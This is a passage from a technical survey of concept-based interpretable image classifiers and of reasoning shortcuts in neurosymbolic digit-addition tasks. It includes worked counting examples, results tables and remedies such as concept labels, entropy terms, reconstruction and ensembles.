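People clearly saw something consistent in most of BotCL's concepts. The evidence that they saw different things in different concepts is weaker for birds, because BotCL's overlap there is closer to the random result than to the hand-marked one.

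The bird vocabulary had separate groups for body parts, colours, textures, actions and backgrounds. People could describe a concept as both "wing" and "black", and these were among the most common answers. As with the lit red railway lamps, such an answer can't show which of the two properties the score depends on.

### Self-explaining networks and prototype networks

BotCL took the reconstruction loss from an earlier design. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, compute each class score as

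f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x) hᵢ(x)

where hᵢ(x) is the score of concept i and θᵢ(x) is its relevance. In BotCL a concept has the same weight for a class in every image, but here a second network computes the relevance from the image itself. A stability loss keeps the relevances from changing abruptly between similar images. On MNIST, accuracy was 99.1 per cent without this loss and 98.7 per cent with the heaviest weight they tried.

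Since the relevances also depend on the image, class information can reach the output without passing through the concept scores. The concepts can also be crude. On small colour photographs, they captured dominant colours and patterns such as stripes, and the network misclassified a deer as a ship, apparently because the background was blue. Sinha and Zhang describe a similar problem with dashboard-camera images, where background features dominated the concepts and the model failed to account for red lights.

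Prototype networks explain a classification by pointing to similar patches in training images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested one such network, ProtoPNet, on CUB, with ten prototypes for each species. The network finds the patch of a new image closest to each prototype and converts the squared distance d² into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. For one clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity was 3.95 to a head from its own species and 1.45 to the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

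Training pulls at least one patch of each image towards a prototype of its own class and pushes the image's patches away from the prototypes of other classes. It then replaces each prototype with the features of the nearest training patch from the same class, so every prototype corresponds to part of a training photograph.

This makes a prototype easy to show, but it may still be hard to name. Similarity to a patch of a sparrow's head, for example, could depend on the patch's colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes a method for explaining the prototypes themselves. Prototypes are also less like shared concepts, because training penalises a prototype that closely matches another species. ProtoPNet needs 2,000 prototypes for CUB, whereas BotCL used 50 concepts.

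### Richer concepts in a 2025 model

In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) argue that a single number per concept limits accuracy when there are few concepts. Their model, LCBM, gives each concept a yes-or-no score and an embedding of 128 numbers. It is trained to classify and reconstruct images, and a further loss term controls how often each concept is active. This term applies to the average over a batch of images. With a target of 20 per cent, the network can therefore mark a concept as clearly present in a fifth of the images and absent in the rest, instead of giving it a probability of 0.2 in every image.

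The table compares class accuracy, in per cent, and the F1 of matched concepts.

| Model | CUB accuracy | CUB concept F1 | CIFAR100 accuracy | CIFAR100 concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 67.96 | – | 59.51 | – |
| Self-explaining network | 44.84 | 0.41 | 43.46 | 0.44 |
| ProtoPNet | 55.80 | 0.28 | 50.81 | 0.31 |
| BotCL, contrastive | 51.12 | 0.37 | 33.72 | 0.40 |
| LCBM | 60.52 | 0.55 | 57.92 | 0.60 |

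BotCL's accuracy on CUB is much lower here than the 74.0 per cent in its own paper, probably because these experiments kept the backbone fixed. LCBM is the best concept-based model on both datasets. On CUB, LCBM is 7.4 points less accurate than the ordinary network, although the paper puts the loss at no more than 1 or 2 per cent. With a stronger backbone, the gap shrinks to 0.6 points.

The improvement in concept F1 is large, but an F1 of 0.55 on birds still means many errors. On CIFAR100, the reference concepts are 20 broader categories, such as flowers or large carnivores, and each class belongs to one of them. A high score there therefore shows that the network groups classes much as people do, but not that it detects visual properties within an image.

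As in the concept embedding models tested on birds, the embeddings can contain details missing from the scores. In the paper's example, the embedding for a "vehicle" concept might include colour and size.

In a study with 72 participants, LCBM's concepts were easier to recognise than BotCL's. People were up to 25 percentage points better at finding an intruder among five images and up to 64 points better at choosing another image that belonged to the concept. One of the sample questions has the same ambiguity as the red octagon, since the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat.

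## Digits learned from their sums: how many concept readings fit the labels

BotCL had to learn both its concepts and the rule that turns them into classes. Digit addition is simpler because the rule is given. The concepts are the digits, and the network is trained on pairs of handwritten digits labeled only with their sum. Since the rule is ordinary addition, we can count exactly how many ways of reading the digits fit the labels.

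For each image, the network outputs a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. DeepProbLog, a common method for this task, then adds up the probabilities of all pairs with the right sum. For images x₁ and x₂ and a sum y, it computes

p(y | x₁, x₂) = Σᵢ p(i | x₁) · p(y − i | x₂)

Training raises this probability for the correct sum. If the images show a 2 and a 3, a network that predicts 2 and 3 with probability 1 gives the sum 5 a probability of 1, but so does a network that predicts 4 and 1 with probability 1.

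### Six readings of the same digits

Suppose the training data contain only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Suppose also that the network reads all images of a digit the same way, though not necessarily correctly. The first sum forces it to read 0 as 0, and the second then forces it to read 1 as 1. But nothing fixes the 2. If the network reads 2 as a, it only has to read 3 as 5 − a and 4 as 6 − a. All three readings lie between 0 and 9 when a is between 0 and 5, which gives six possibilities:

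| 2 read as | 3 read as | 4 read as | Answer for 2 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

All six readings get every training label right, and would do the same on new images of the same four sums. Adding 2 + 2 = 4 to the training data leaves only the intended reading, as the last column shows. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 instead would also work. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) adds that sum first to a similar dataset, to test whether wrong readings disappear as more sums are added.

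A reasoning shortcut is a wrong reading of the concepts that still gives correct labels. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, describe a reading as a map α from the true concepts to the predicted ones. If β is the rule that turns concepts into a label, α fits the training data when

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g of true concepts in the data

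The number of shortcuts is the number of maps that satisfy this condition, minus one for the correct map, which gives five in the example. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the search for such maps as a constraint satisfaction problem, like a Sudoku. The search needs only the rule and the list of combinations, so it can reveal an ambiguous task before anyone trains a network.

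### When labels determine the concepts

If the training data include all 100 pairs of digits, the sums 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on through 9 + 9 determine every digit. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) therefore uses the full task as a reference that has no deterministic shortcuts. A deterministic shortcut is one that gives each combination a single definite reading.

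However, this is only true if the network processes each image separately. A network that sees both images at once can read a pair as any other pair with the same sum, for example (2, 3) as (0, 5), while still reading (2, 2) correctly. If n pairs share a sum, there are nⁿ ways to read them. Multiplying over all 19 sums gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ readings.

Marconato and colleagues tested this with DeepProbLog and two other methods that use the addition rule. The semantic loss penalises concepts that are inconsistent with the label, and logic tensor networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. Among models that fitted the labels almost perfectly, between 83 and 100 per cent learned a shortcut when they processed both images together, but none did when they processed the images separately.

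Even with separate processing, the label may contain too little information to determine how the network reads each digit. If the label gives only whether the sum is odd or even, the network can read each even digit as any even digit and each odd digit as any odd digit, or swap the two groups. This gives 2 × 5¹⁰, or about 19.5 million, readings that fit all 100 pairs.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, prove that labels determine the concepts under these conditions:

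- Each image determines its concepts. A scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7 violates this.
- The concepts determine the label.
- No deterministic shortcut fits the training data.
- The model can't gain by dividing its probability between concepts that lead to different labels. Addition meets this condition, since dividing it equally between 0 + 1 and 0 + 2 gives each sum a probability of only a half.
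- The model fits the labels as well as possible, with unlimited data.

Real training can only approximate the last condition. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026), a network that processes each image separately learns from 6,000 random pairs drawn from 15,000 images, so an image appears less than once on average. If the network reads one 2 as a 3 and its partner, a 3, as a 2, the sum is still correct, and there may be no other pair to expose the mistake. The network's training label accuracy of more than 99.8 per cent therefore doesn't guarantee that it reads every training digit correctly.

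### When the network also has to learn the rule

Without the addition rule, 2 + 2 = 4 no longer determines how the network reads the digits. A network could use just three symbols, reading 0 and 3 as A, 1 and 4 as B, and 2 as C, and learn that A + A = 0, A + B = 1, C + A = 5, C + B = 6 and C + C = 4. This fits all five sums but gives 0 for 3 + 3.

Bortolotti and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut because the concepts and the rule can both be wrong. They don't count renamed concepts as a mistake if the rule accounts for the new names. For example, a network may label every 2 as "seven" and every 7 as "two" if its rule reverses the swap. They therefore match the learned concepts to the true ones before scoring them, as with BotCL's unnamed concepts.

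The odd-or-even task with only a few digits has 63 shortcuts when the rule is given and about 111,000 when the network learns it. The second number overstates the difference because many of the learned rules differ only in entries that the network never uses. Treating those rules as identical leaves about 127 shortcuts.

They trained several models on all pairs of digits, without concept labels. Each model processed the two digits separately. The table gives F1 scores as percentages. Deep Symbolic Learning learns its rule as a lookup table that maps pairs of symbols to labels.

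| Model | Rule | Sum: labels | Sum: concepts | Odd or even: labels | Odd or even: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Given | 98 | 99 | 99 | 43 |
| Concept bottleneck | Learned | 98 | 99 | 90 | 9 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | Learned | 96 | 98 | 94 | 7 |
| Same, with probabilistic logic | Learned | 91 | 92 | 99 | 7 |
| Self-explaining network | Learned | 97 | 80 | 99 | 49 |

The models learn the digits well from sums but poorly from odd-or-even labels, although most predict both kinds of label accurately. A network would get a concept F1 of 7 per cent if it used only two digits, one for all even images and one for all odd ones. Each of the two would have an F1 of one-third and the other eight would have zero, for an average of 6.7 per cent.

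The good results on sums also depended on the training method. The concept bottleneck was trained with an extra term that encouraged it to use all ten digits. Without this term, its label score was still 98 per cent, but its concept score fell to 74 and the score for its rule fell from 100 to 37. A model can therefore fit the labels well and still fall short of the theorem's guarantee, even though the task has no shortcuts.

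In another experiment, the bottleneck's training data contained no even digit followed by an odd one. The bottleneck could therefore reduce each digit to 0 or 1 and learn subtraction instead of addition. Its label F1 on the missing combination was 1 per cent. Adding labels for every concept raised this to 40 per cent, and it reached 97 per cent only when the rule was also trained directly. In all these cases, the score on combinations included in training was at least 97 per cent.

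### A few concept labels

Marconato and colleagues tested remedies on a dataset with eight sums, four of them using only even digits and four only odd ones:

- 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12
- 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12

If the network reads 0 as t, the even sums force it to read 2 as 2 + t, 4 as 4 + t, 6 as 6 − t and 8 as 8 − t. All of these are valid digits when t is between 0 and 5. The odd digits also have six possible readings, so 36 combinations fit the labels. (The paper gives seven for each half, but its equations allow only six.)

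Labelling the 4s and 9s should be enough to determine all ten digits, since a correct 4 means that t is 0, and a correct 9 does the same for the odd half. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, for labels and then concepts. The entropy term rewards the network for using all ten digits equally often.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
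| Labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Labels and entropy term | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Labelling two digits helped little by itself. This is consistent with the calculation, which assumes that the network fits both the sums and the concept labels. DeepProbLog failed to learn even the 4s and 9s correctly, and the logic tensor network kept a shortcut that used only three digits. The entropy term seems to have helped both methods move away from such solutions. The semantic loss improved less, perhaps because it predicts the sum with a separate network layer and so depends less on the digits.

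Concept labels also helped on real driving scenes. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog to choose among four actions using 21 concepts, such as a red light or a person on the road. Concept labels raised its concept F1 from 39.4 to 60.5 per cent, while its label F1 fell from 71.4 to 68.2.

More images of ordinary traffic might not have the same effect. If a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, a network can confuse the two in every possible scene and still stop correctly. The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency.

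### Reconstruction and additional tasks

A reconstruction loss, as in BotCL, discourages the network from reading two digits the same way. In the example with four sums, this would be enough to rule out the five wrong readings, because each gives two digits the same value, such as reading both 2 and 4 as 3. With the even and odd sums, requiring ten different values reduces the 36 readings to two. One is correct, and the other reads 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1, 3 and 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 as 6, 8, 0, 2, 4. A single correct concept label would then decide between them.

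This reasoning assumes that the network keeps the digit separate from the handwriting style. To redraw an image, the network also needs numbers for style, such as slant and thickness. If those numbers also encode the digit, the drawing can be accurate even when the concept is wrong. Reconstruction is also hard to optimise, and in the experiment it lowered the label scores of two of the three methods.

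Even perfect reconstruction would leave 2 × (5!)², or 28,800, readings for the odd-or-even task. Bortolotti and colleagues found that neither reconstruction nor the entropy term improved the concepts or the learned rule on this task. Contrastive learning, which encourages similar concept scores for altered copies of an image, stopped the network from merging digits but didn't make it read them correctly.

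Training on several tasks that share the same concepts can remove shortcuts without any concept labels. Marconato and colleagues used the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). The sums of these pairs stay the same if 0, 1, 2 and 3 are read as 1, 0, 1 and 4. The products rule out this reading, because 0 × 2 = 0 would become 1 × 1 = 1. But the products alone don't determine how the 2 is read, since it appears only with a 0. With the semantic loss, the concept F1 was 0 per cent for sums alone, 76.1 for products alone and 99.8 for both together, while the label F1 never fell below 99.5. The method depends on finding a second task with a known rule that excludes the remaining wrong readings.

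Separate processing also requires cutting the image into one piece per concept. This is easy for two digits side by side, but not for the colour and shape of a traffic sign.

### Ensembles that show which concepts are uncertain

When no remedy is available, a model can at least flag the concepts that the labels don't determine. A single network's confidence doesn't identify them, because a network that predicts two digits independently and assigns probability 1 to a sum of 5 must also assign probability 1 to one value for each digit, even if those values are wrong.

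An ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, can reveal the ambiguity if its members learn different readings. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain that uncertainty in such an ensemble shows which concepts the shortcuts affect. In the four-sum example, six networks that each learned one of the six possible readings would agree on 0 and 1 but give six different answers for 2, 3 and 4. A person could then label a few 2s, which would settle the 3s and 4s as well.

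This fails if all the networks learn the same shortcut, since the ensemble will then be confident and wrong. Ensemble training can include a term that rewards disagreement, but that doesn't guarantee the members find every reading. The version that Bortolotti and colleagues tested, when it also has to learn the rule, learns it with the first network and keeps it fixed for the others. The ensemble can then expose different readings under that rule, but not a mistake in the rule. On the odd-or-even task, the ensemble's label F1 was 99 per cent and its concept F1 was 30 per cent.
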